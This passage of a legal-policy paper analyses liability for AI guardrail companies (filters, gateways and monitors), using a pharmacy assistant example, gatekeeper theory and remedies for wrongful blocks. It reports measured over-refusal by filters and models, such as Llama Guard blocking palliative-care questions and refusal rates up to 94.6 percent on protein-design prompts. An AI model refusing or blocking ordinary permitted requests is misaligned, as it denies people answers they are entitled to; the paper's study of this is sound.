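Li and colleagues give slightly different rates for some filters elsewhere in the paper, so small gaps mean little. The large gap between OpenAI's filter and the rest shows the trade-off well. The questions that Llama Guard wrongly blocked included one about which drugs relieve breathing distress in dying patients.

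Over-blocking means blocking more than would be best for everyone together, so a high rate of wrongful blocks does not prove it. Suppose a pharmacy receives 10,000 questions, 100 of them dangerous, and the filters perform as they did in the test. Llama Guard would stop about 53 more dangerous questions than OpenAI's filter, and about 713 more harmless ones. If answering a harmless question is worth €30 to a patient, Llama Guard would cost patients about €21,400 more. That cost is justified if answering the extra dangerous questions would have caused more than about €400 of harm each on average, which is plausible for questions about poisons.

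However, blocking a dangerous question can also remove good advice. One of the models in the study already handled almost all the harmful questions safely, and often told the user where to find proper help. Adding Llama Guard cut its unsafe answers from 1.6 to 0.1 percent, but its score for safe and useful guidance fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100. The score fell because the filter blocked nearly every answer, including the kind that the man with paracetamol poisoning needs.

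Results for the same family of filters vary with the version and the prompts. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) found that Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.83 percent. One competing filter rejected one of those prompts and another rejected three, but both let more attacks through. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filters and found that the balance between misses and wrongful blocks varied widely. The ShieldGemma filters and LlamaGuard-2 wrongly blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content.

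Figures from ordinary use are more informative than figures from tests designed to provoke mistakes. *PGuard* (2026), which describes a family of filters released in November, reports both. The filters blocked an average of 3.69 to 5.05 percent of real harmless questions and 2.32 to 2.80 percent of real harmless answers, depending on the version. In two tests made up of harmless questions that resemble dangerous requests, the best version blocked 6.12 percent, while a rival filter blocked 22.41 percent. Developers have an interest in choosing flattering comparisons, but even these figures imply that a busy service would turn away thousands of harmless questions a day.

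Measurements of over-blocking by language or group are scarce. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates, from assumed rather than measured error rates, that an input filter and an output filter together block 4.9 percent of legitimate requests. It adds that multilingual classifiers raise the figure. The evidence about older software is firmer. In 2019 American researchers found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English.

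Current filters may do better or worse, but an average would not show which. A filter that wrongly blocks 2 percent of requests from nine tenths of its users and 22 percent from the remaining tenth has an average rate of 4 percent, similar to the published figures.

### How often the models themselves refuse

Models can refuse requests even when no separate filter intervenes. On everyday questions, they have become much better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on six models given thousands of harmless prompts from well-known tests of excessive refusal. The models' scores were nearly perfect on the classic tests.

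Specialists can still face frequent refusals, depending on the model. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts. Each set of three prompts kept the task the same but changed the protein from a harmless human one to one from a dangerous germ, and then to one from a tightly controlled germ or toxin. In May 2026, outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent across the models.

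Some of those refusals were surely right, because a third of the prompts involved the riskiest proteins. But the models that refused most often were not the best at separating the riskiest prompts from the harmless ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 was the best at this, and it ranked seventh in how often it refused.

Anthropic's models refused far more than most, and 99.8 percent of their outright refusals fell under the same safety-policy code. Weidener and colleagues therefore suspect that the cause lies in how users reach the models, not in the models' weights. That would make the refusals a guardrail effect, though the researchers could only observe them from outside. The researchers work for a company that had encountered such refusals in its own projects.

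### Did liability cause the errors?

None of these AI measurements shows why a filter or model makes mistakes. A classifier can block a question about palliative care because its training data contained few such questions, and this could happen even in a country with no tort law. A company may also choose a strict setting because it fears a scandal, wants to keep an advertiser or worries about biological weapons.

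*RefusalBench* gives some reason to doubt that law alone explains how often models refuse. A company's home country did not predict its models' refusal rates, and American companies, which face broadly the same domestic law, were split between high and low rates. The comparison is weak because the sample included only one European model and most of the companies sell in many countries, but it suggests that company policy explains more of the variation than national law does.

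LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* warns that unclear liability rules might make models overly cautious and less useful for teaching and research. This prediction is reasonable, and experience with copyright notices and FOSTA supports it, but the guide presents it as a possibility rather than a finding.

A convincing test would compare the same vendor's thresholds before and after a change in liability, for both affected and unaffected customers. This may soon be possible in Europe, where new product liability rules are taking effect at different times in different countries. Vendors would have to set their thresholds separately for each country and disclose them to researchers.

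### From public posts to private chats

Abiri (2025) argues in *Generative AI as Digital Media* that chatbots are the next step after search engines and social media, since all three use algorithms to control what people see and a few large companies dominate each. If so, evidence from those earlier platforms should be a fair guide to AI. The basic incentive to over-block does carry over, because a filter vendor earns almost nothing from any one answer and could owe a great deal for a bad one.

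Copyright owners search public websites and send millions of notices, but outsiders cannot see private chats and so rarely complain about them. A false claim about a stranger also does less damage when only one person reads it. H is therefore probably lower for chats than for public posts in defamation and copyright cases, but it may be higher for medical advice, because users act on personal answers.

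In a chat, the same person is often at risk both from harmful answers that a filter misses and from useful answers that it wrongly blocks. The methotrexate patient wants answers that are safe and useful. A company that deals with her directly has some reason to weigh both, whereas a message board has little reason to care about a stranger defamed by one of its users. That incentive disappears when the likely victim is an outsider, such as a pensioner targeted by a fraudster, and it weakens when the filter belongs to a vendor the patient has never heard of.

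Wu also assumes a human speaker who cares more about the message than the intermediary does, but a model's answer may have no such speaker. If a court treats the model provider as the author, as the Munich court treated Google, the provider faces liability designed for speakers, and by Wu's reasoning its blocking is not collateral censorship. The provider can still block too much, because the answer can be valuable to the person who asked.

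Wrongful blocks in chats may do less harm in most cases, because a user who sees a refusal can rephrase the question at once. They are also harder to study. Researchers can find the gap left by a deleted public comment, and Urban and colleagues had an archive of notices, but nobody outside the company can count the answers blocked in patients' chats.

### Does competition solve the problem?

Companies that refuse too much lose customers, and defenders of liability argue that this limits over-blocking. Abiri cites the law professor Jack Balkin's view that platforms have more reason to moderate well when they have more rivals. The formula can include this effect. If a wrongful refusal has a 1 percent chance of driving away a customer who would have brought €500 in profit, it costs the company €5 on average, just as if the law had set L at €5. In the earlier example, €5 was enough for the vendor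 to pass the answer.

Some evidence suggests that this works. Weidener and colleagues note that leading AI companies now advertise lower rates of wrongful refusal with each new model, and nearly perfect scores on the classic tests suggest real progress. The services that resisted doubtful copyright notices were often those that depended on their users' loyalty.

Wu accepts that market forces may reduce over-blocking but doubts they can eliminate it, because users often lack a real choice or the information to make one. Both problems are serious for guardrails. A patient is unlikely to change pharmacies because an assistant refused one question, and she can't compare filters she doesn't know exist. The pharmacy can switch vendors, but it learns of a wrongful block only if a patient complains or it checks its logs.

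Competition also works best for common questions, because a company will notice if it annoys millions of people but may not notice if it turns away a few hundred toxicologists. Competition also gives companies no commercial reason to protect people who aren't their customers. A gateway that attracts users by refusing almost nothing may please both novelists and fraudsters, but the pensioners who lose their savings to the fraudsters aren't its customers.

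## Comparing rules for sharing responsibility

Market pressure does little to protect the pensioners, so they depend on the law. Holding the fraudster liable may not help them, because he may be anonymous, abroad or penniless. Lawmakers therefore often place liability on a company that could have stopped him by refusing to serve him. Legal scholars call such a company a gatekeeper and have argued for decades about when it should be liable for someone else's wrongdoing.

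### When to make a gatekeeper liable

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who neither commit a wrong nor mainly benefit from it, but might be able to prevent it. He was thinking of accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied the theory to the internet and set out Kraakman's four conditions:

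- the misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it;
- the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent it;
- the gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else he could go;
- legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent people who deal with the gatekeeper.

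The gateway the fraudster uses meets the first two conditions. Penalties hardly deter a man the police cannot find, and the gateway earns fees from him but nothing from the pensioners. The third condition is harder to meet, because he can respond to expulsion by joining another gateway or running a downloadable model on his own computer. Meeting the fourth depends on how many false alarms the gateway's staff must read to find him.

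The theory fits the methotrexate accident less well because nobody meant any harm, and the pharmacy is a known business that can pay, so the threat of liability should already make it careful. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it to the liability of the firm and its staff deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives. By that test, a patient who wants to sue the filter vendor as well as the pharmacy should be able to identify something the vendor could do that the pharmacy could not.

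Strict liability for gatekeepers has another drawback. *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani, 2003) warned that gatekeepers will raise their prices to cover the risk, which may drive out only the honest customers. Suppose a gateway has 100 customers, two of whom are fraudsters it cannot identify. Each fraudster causes €50,000 of losses a year. The gateway must pay for these losses, so it adds €1,000 to every customer's annual fee. Forty honest customers leave because the service is not worth the extra fee to them, but the fraudsters stay because they earn far more than €1,000. The gateway must now recover the same €100,000 from 60 customers, so the extra charge rises to about €1,667 and more honest customers leave.

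Hamdani also recognised that liability gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor their customers. If the gateway could find both fraudsters with checks costing €200 per customer, it would spend €20,000 to avoid paying €100,000. Strict liability therefore works much better when a gatekeeper can tell fraudulent customers from honest ones.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and later a judge, argued that the loss should generally fall on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost.

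Suppose the pharmacy has a one in five chance each year of a wrong dose that causes €300,000 of harm, an expected loss of €60,000 a year. The gateway could stop retrying refusals for €500 a year. The filter vendor could build and maintain a dose check for €40,000, and the pharmacy could pay a pharmacist €50,000 to read answers before patients see them. If each precaution would prevent the accident on its own, the gateway is the cheapest cost avoider.

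The ranking changes if the vendor sells its dose check to 500 pharmacies, because the cost falls to €80 per pharmacy. Ending the retries prevents only accidents that begin with a refusal, while a dose check could also catch errors in the large model's own answers.

Courts rarely have figures like these. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed a less demanding test. The court only has to decide which party was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. That party bears the loss even if it was not careless, so the court does not need to work out whether a precaution was worth its cost.

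In this case, this usually means the pharmacy, because it knows that patients ask about doses and can give its suppliers instructions. But if the gateway retried refusals by default and barely mentioned it, the pharmacy had no reason to make the comparison, and the gateway was better placed to make it. The patient is never better placed, because she does not know that the gateway or the filter exists.

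### When each firm relies on the others

Both approaches are easiest to apply when one firm is clearly best placed to prevent the harm. In AI supply chains, several firms may each be able to prevent the same harm, and sharing liability among them can leave each with too little incentive to do so.

Suppose the pharmacy and the vendor would split the expected loss of €60,000 equally. A check that prevents this loss and costs €40,000 is worth buying, but a firm that buys it alone saves itself only €30,000, so neither does. They could agree to share the price, which is manageable for two firms with a contract but difficult for five firms that have never all met.

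Firms may also skip a cheap precaution because each assumes the other is taking it. If the check cost €10,000, either firm would pay for it unless it expected the other to. But the pharmacy may assume that a product called a safety filter checks doses, while the vendor may assume that the pharmacy's own pharmacists check them. Joint and several liability, as in the EU's product liability directive, helps the patient collect compensation, but it does not correct either firm's assumption.

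In *Multiple Gatekeepers*, Tuch studied this problem among lawyers, bankers and accountants working on the same business deal. Earlier theory had mostly assumed a single gatekeeper, or several that could each stop a fraud alone. Tuch compared interdependent gatekeepers to joint tortfeasors, people who together cause one injury. He found that American securities law left gaps where firms had divided the work, and suggested reforms to make them cooperate.

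Advisers on a business deal usually know who the other advisers are, but a filter vendor may not know which gateway its customer uses, so guardrail companies need a simpler form of cooperation. The pharmacy could keep a written list of the main dangers that names one firm as responsible for each. If the vendor had accepted responsibility for doses, it would face the whole €60,000 and so would buy even the €40,000 check. If no firm would accept that responsibility, the pharmacy would at least find out before a patient was harmed.

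### Vendors that cannot pay

Liability is less of a threat to a firm whose debts exceed its assets. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof because anyone who wins a judgment against it can collect little.

Suppose an €800 test would cut the chance of a €300,000 accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The test would reduce expected harm by €3,000, so it is worth running. But a vendor with assets of only €50,000 can lose no more than that. Under strict liability, the test would cut the vendor's expected payment from €1,000 to €500, so the vendor will not spend €800 on it.

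A negligence rule works better here. If running the test counts as reasonable care, a vendor that runs it owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. Running the test saves the vendor the full €1,000, so it pays for the test. Even a negligence rule stops working if the vendor is poor enough. With assets of €30,000, the vendor would save only €600 by being careful, which is not enough to cover the test.

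A rich company can create the same problem on purpose by putting its filter business into a subsidiary with little money. New York taxi owners used to do something similar by spreading their cabs across many small companies.

Lawmakers could require vendors to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, points out that these requirements may keep out useful firms that have little money. Compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful if the insurer can observe how careful they are, and less careful if it cannot. An insurer can test a filter by sending it thousands of dangerous answers. It would have more trouble checking whether a monitor's staff read flagged conversations attentively, so compulsory insurance suits filters better than monitors.

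Another solution is to hold the pharmacy liable for its vendor's failures, as EU product liability law often does. This gives the pharmacy a reason to check that the vendor can pay.

### Firms that certify and firms that filter

*AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) examines auditors, law firms, specialist start-ups and officially accredited bodies that check whether a company's AI complies with the law. Langenbucher rejects strict liability for them and prefers transparency and governance duties, with hardly any role for liability.

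Liability for certification is already uncertain, as the case of the French breast implant maker PIP shows. PIP filled its implants with industrial silicone, and TÜV Rheinland, the German testing company that assessed its compliance with EU rules, did not discover the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a company had no general obligation to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records, and left compensation to national law. German courts then cleared TÜV, while French courts found it negligent for the same conduct.

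Langenbucher argues that strict liability suits AI certification less well than financial auditing, where it is already controversial. Terms such as "fairness" have no settled meaning, so a certifier cannot be sure what it must look for. The same reasoning applies to a filter for hateful speech, but hardly to one that checks methotrexate doses, because doctors agree that the doses should be weekly.

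A certifier also examines only part of the system, often to answer one narrow question, so it is seldom the cheapest cost avoider. Most of this argument does not apply to a live filter. The filter lacks the patient's medical history, but it receives every answer and can stop a bad one before she reads it, whereas a certifier has usually finished its work months earlier.

The public tends to think that a certificate covers more than it does, and this is just as true of filters. A patient who sees an assistant labelled "protected" will probably assume that something checks the doses. Courts should therefore hesitate to hold a vendor liable for dangers it plainly told the pharmacy its filter did not cover, unless the vendor encouraged the wrong impression.

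Fear for their reputation normally keeps auditors honest, because one scandal can drive away many clients. Langenbucher notes that new firms have no reputation to lose and may do better by giving clients the favourable result they want. Start-up filter vendors have no reputation either, but a pharmacy usually wants a filter that works and can test it. A vendor is still tempted to supply a lax filter if the pharmacy cares more about complaints over blocked questions than about rare poisonings.

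Fear of strict liability can also make certifiers recommend more precautions than are worthwhile. This concern is greater for filters, because a vendor can make one stricter in seconds by changing a threshold, and patients bear most of the burden.

Together, these reasons support limiting a filter vendor's liability to the dangers it undertook to catch, rather than exempting the vendor. The European product liability directive already treats the two kinds of firm differently, since it covers filter vendors as manufacturers but does not cover bodies that certify products.

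### Five rules applied to the pharmacy

Five broad rules are available. To compare them, suppose the gateway retried refusals by default and mentioned this only in passing. The vendor sold a filter for hate, violence and self-harm, and said clearly that the filter did not check doses. The pharmacy never tested the assistant on doses, and its message after a block contained no emergency number. The methotrexate patient and the man with paracetamol poisoning each suffer €300,000 of harm. The table leaves out the model provider.

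| Rule for guardrail companies | Who pays for the wrong dose | Who answers for the wrongful block | What the firms would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Pharmacy | Pharmacy, for its message | The pharmacy tests more; the gateway and vendor do what customers pay for |
| Liability after notice | Pharmacy, and the gateway if it had ignored an earlier report | Pharmacy, and the vendor if the rule also covers reports of wrongful blocks | The gateway and vendor open complaint channels and block what people report |
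| Negligence measured by control | Pharmacy and gateway | Pharmacy, and the vendor if it tested poorly | The gateway separates refusals from outages; the vendor and pharmacy keep test records |
| Strict liability with recourse | Pharmacy and gateway, which then divide the cost | Pharmacy and vendor, which then divide the cost | The gateway and vendor insure, raise prices, block more or turn away medical customers |
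| Conditional safe harbour | Pharmacy, and the gateway if it missed the conditions | Pharmacy, and the vendor if it missed the conditions | The gateway and vendor test, keep logs and hear appeals, up to the required level |

Goldman is a prominent defender of broad immunity for online intermediaries. Immunity spares a small vendor the cost of a trial and removes a legal reason to over-block. Zittrain credits light regulation with letting the internet thrive. But he adds that American law could be restrained because it could still enlist intermediaries against the worst harms, so his history does not support unconditional immunity. In the pharmacy's case, immunity would mean that the gateway is not liable, even though it could have prevented the accident for €500. The pharmacy could have demanded a different default in its contract, but only if it had known about the existing one.

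European hosting law supports liability after notice, which resembles an older rule for booksellers. Perry and Zarsky explain that traditional American defamation law made distributors such as bookshops liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that a book was defamatory. The advantage is that a company can wait for a specific complaint instead of reading everyone's conversations. But the first patient to receive the wrong dose gets no compensation from the gateway, and in private chats there may be few complaints before somebody is hurt. After a complaint, the company's easiest response is to block every question that mentions methotrexate.

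Under a negligence rule based on control, each company's liability would depend on what it could realistically have done. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* favours a version of this rule. The idea is familiar from everyday law. Lichtman (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, notes that American courts sometimes hold a bar liable for serving a customer who then injures someone while driving drunk, or a car's owner liable for an accident caused by a borrower.

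Under this rule the gateway pays for its default, and the vendor pays nothing for a danger it had openly excluded. The main drawback is uncertainty, because a small vendor cannot know in advance how much testing a court will think reasonable. Experts are also expensive. Companies could also hand over control only on paper. For example, a gateway might give the pharmacy a page of 200 settings and then argue that the pharmacy had chosen them all. A court should therefore consider which company had permission to change a setting, and also which one understood it and could change it in practice.

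In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, Partnoy (2001) proposed making financial gatekeepers strictly liable for securities fraud damages that their clients have to pay, even if the gatekeepers had investigated carefully. A gatekeeper could limit its liability only by agreeing to cover a percentage of those damages and disclosing that percentage. Under this rule, a gateway company that disclosed 10 percent would owe at most €30,000 for the methotrexate accident. Pharmacies could compare the percentages that gateway companies would accept, and a high percentage would suggest that a company was confident in its product.

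The main objection to strict liability is that it would make online gatekeepers too cautious, as Hamdani (2002) argues in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, add that liability which firms can neither manage nor insure would hinder the use of AI agents. They have a stake in this argument because they propose a registration system meant to make such liability manageable, but small vendors do have few ways to absorb a €300,000 claim. Strict liability does treat the two injured patients alike, but it does much less for people whose losses are purely economic.

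### Safe harbours that a company must earn

A safe harbour can be conditional on precautions such as testing and logging. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence to certain claims over data breaches if their security programmes follow a recognised standard. In 2025 a California bill, SB 813, proposed something similar for AI developers certified by state-approved private bodies, but it did not become law that year.

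"Safe harbour" can also mean protection for the people who do the testing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend it for good-faith researchers and auditors who follow best practice, and want it designed to avoid a gap in liability. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, also support safe harbours for outside evaluators. Neither proposal would protect a filter vendor from an injured patient's claim just because an auditor had examined its filter.

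Lawmakers would struggle to decide how much protection from liability to offer. Suppose testing, logging and appeals cost a vendor €30,000 a year. The vendor will not join if its expected liability is €10,000. It will join if that figure is €200,000, but complete protection would then take up to €200,000 a year from injured people. The Harvard forum's article describes the same dilemma in a proposal for financial gatekeepers. Giving gatekeepers immunity could weaken existing deterrence, but without it the proposal might just be another burden.

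Partial protection would reduce the problem. Courts could presume that a certified vendor took reasonable care, and a patient could rebut that presumption with evidence that the vendor had ignored a known fault. Alternatively, the law could cap the vendor's liability and require the vendor to carry insurance up to the cap. The patient could then still collect something, and the vendor would know its maximum loss.

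The quality of the audit matters as much as the size of the reward. Eckstein and Shapira argue in *Compliance Gatekeepers* that enforcers should give companies credit for relying on outside experts only if those experts face a meaningful threat of liability, or at least transparency. Otherwise a vendor could pay a lenient auditor for a certificate and use it to defend against patients' claims. The threat of liability is hard to reconcile with legal protection for auditors. One solution would be to shield an auditor that tested honestly and missed something, but not one that reported tests it never ran.

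Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. An audit of a filter could lapse the day the vendor updates its classifier. The vendor could keep its protection by rerunning a fixed set of tests before each release and having a fuller audit once a year. Those tests must include harmless questions, because a filter that blocks everything would pass any test with only dangerous ones.

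### Why rules made in advance need liability behind them

Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) argued in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* that liability should be the main mechanism for regulating AI, even if regulators can also require testing and logs directly. They thought the draft EU AI Act was very complex because it worked backwards from every possible harm to a list of precautions, and that it relied too much on human oversight. People can usually check only a sample of a system's results, so they tend to miss rare disasters. Kretschmer and colleagues favored liability because a firm that must remedy a breach needs to know what data went into its system and how to retrain it.

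The example of the pharmacy's assistant supports part of their argument, because liability gives the pharmacy a reason to test the assistant even if it is not high-risk under the final Act. But liability cannot replace rules made in advance, because it applies after the injury and has little effect on a vendor with no money or on harms too small for anyone to sue over. Rules can also create the evidence that later claims need, for example by requiring logs.

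A system for reporting accidents would connect the two. Bommasani and colleagues recommend one for AI, since even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. If a second pharmacy learned of the methotrexate accident from a report, it could check its own fallback settings. If it did nothing, it would have a harder time claiming that the danger was unforeseeable.

Public authorities can also sue under general law. Blycha and colleagues report that California filed a case against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled people about safety. The case may show how much care a court expects from a company whose guardrails have failed.

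### Remedies for wrongful blocks

Gatekeeper theory grew out of efforts to stop misconduct, so it barely covers people whom the gatekeeper wrongly turns away. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, criticised it for treating people behind the gate mainly as possible wrongdoers and neglecting their rights to free speech and privacy. She proposed that a gatekeeper's responsibilities should grow with its influence over democratic discussion. A medicines assistant has little such influence, but her criticism still applies, because a rule aimed only at misses would overlook some of a patient's interests.

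The easiest remedy is to tell users why their question was blocked. The pharmacy's message could say that software had blocked the question because it seemed to concern self-harm, and give an emergency number. The man could then rephrase his question or call the number. Naming the category is usually enough, and a more detailed explanation, such as the score and the words that raised it, would help attackers get past the filter.

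Appeals to a human reviewer suit less urgent problems. They would help a novelist whose account a gateway has suspended, but a man with paracetamol poisoning cannot wait two days for a reply. For urgent questions, the pharmacy needs a button that connects the patient to a pharmacist at once. Human review also costs money, so a vendor could reserve it for suspensions and repeated blocks, and use samples of the other complaints to improve the classifier.

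The EU's Digital Services Act already requires these remedies for other services. Hosting services must give reasons when they restrict a user's content as illegal or against their terms. Larger online platforms must also hear appeals free of charge, and may not let software alone decide them. These appeal rights cover services that spread users' content to the public, so they do not apply to a private chat. Lawmakers would need a separate rule for patients whose questions never reach the model.

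Published error rates would help people who never complain. The Act requires many intermediaries to report on the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Langenbucher proposes publishing a certifier's general testing methods and a short certificate or score for each assessed system, which would protect trade secrets. For filters, this could mean publishing a description of the test and two figures for each product, one for misses and one for wrongful blocks. A vendor that published only its miss rate could lower it by blocking more.

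The figures would be comparable only if vendors used the same test. An independent body would have to keep some of the questions secret so that vendors could not train on them. Separate results for each language would show whether a filter worked well in German but badly in Polish. Publishing the figures would influence pharmacies more than patients, because patients do not choose the filter.

None of this compensates the person whose question was blocked. Damages make sense for a serious injury, but proving the value of an ordinary lost answer would cost far more than the answer was worth. A small fixed payment for each block that a reviewer finds wrong would be simpler, and would raise the vendor's cost of blocking in the formula for over-blocking. But it would also attract people who provoke blocks to collect the money, so it would be more practical for the vendor to give the pharmacy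 a discount when the error rate exceeds an agreed limit.

### Different duties for filters, routers and monitors

Zittrain summarises three gatekeeper roles that Kraakman distinguished. A bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test. A whistleblower alerts the authorities to possible wrongdoing. A chaperone has a long relationship with a client and can supervise that client in more complex ways.

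A filter resembles a bouncer because it decides quickly on little information. Its vendor's main duties should be to catch what it promised to catch, measure false positives and false negatives, and tell customers what the filter does not cover. Requiring the vendor to judge whether every medical answer is true would make it a chaperone. Zittrain doubted that bulletin board operators could act as chaperones for defamation, because they would have to assess the truth of everything users posted. The pharmacy is a better chaperone because it has pharmacists and often knows the patient.

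A monitor usually acts too late to stop an answer, so its duty should cover what happens after a flag, including how soon somebody reads it and whom they tell. Like a whistleblower, it needs protection for honest mistakes, whether it reports a harmless user or misses a dangerous one. Otherwise its staff will report harmless users, such as crime novelists, to be safe. It should also have to disclose what share of the traffic it examines, because a duty that applied only to what a company happened to see would strengthen the incentive not to look.

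Routers do not fit any of the three roles neatly. A gateway acts as a bouncer when it refuses a customer, but when it chooses a model, it is more like a pharmacist choosing between two suppliers. The gateway should have a duty to follow the customer's instructions, avoid dangerous defaults and disclose when it substitutes one model for another. It should not have to check every answer merely because it passes the text along.

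Different duties give companies a reason to argue about which label fits them, especially when one product filters, routes and monitors. Attaching each duty to the act would avoid much of this. If a gateway switches models and then runs its own filter on the answer, it should owe a router's duty for the switch and a filter vendor's duty for the check. A patient would still need logs to find out whether the switch or the check went wrong.
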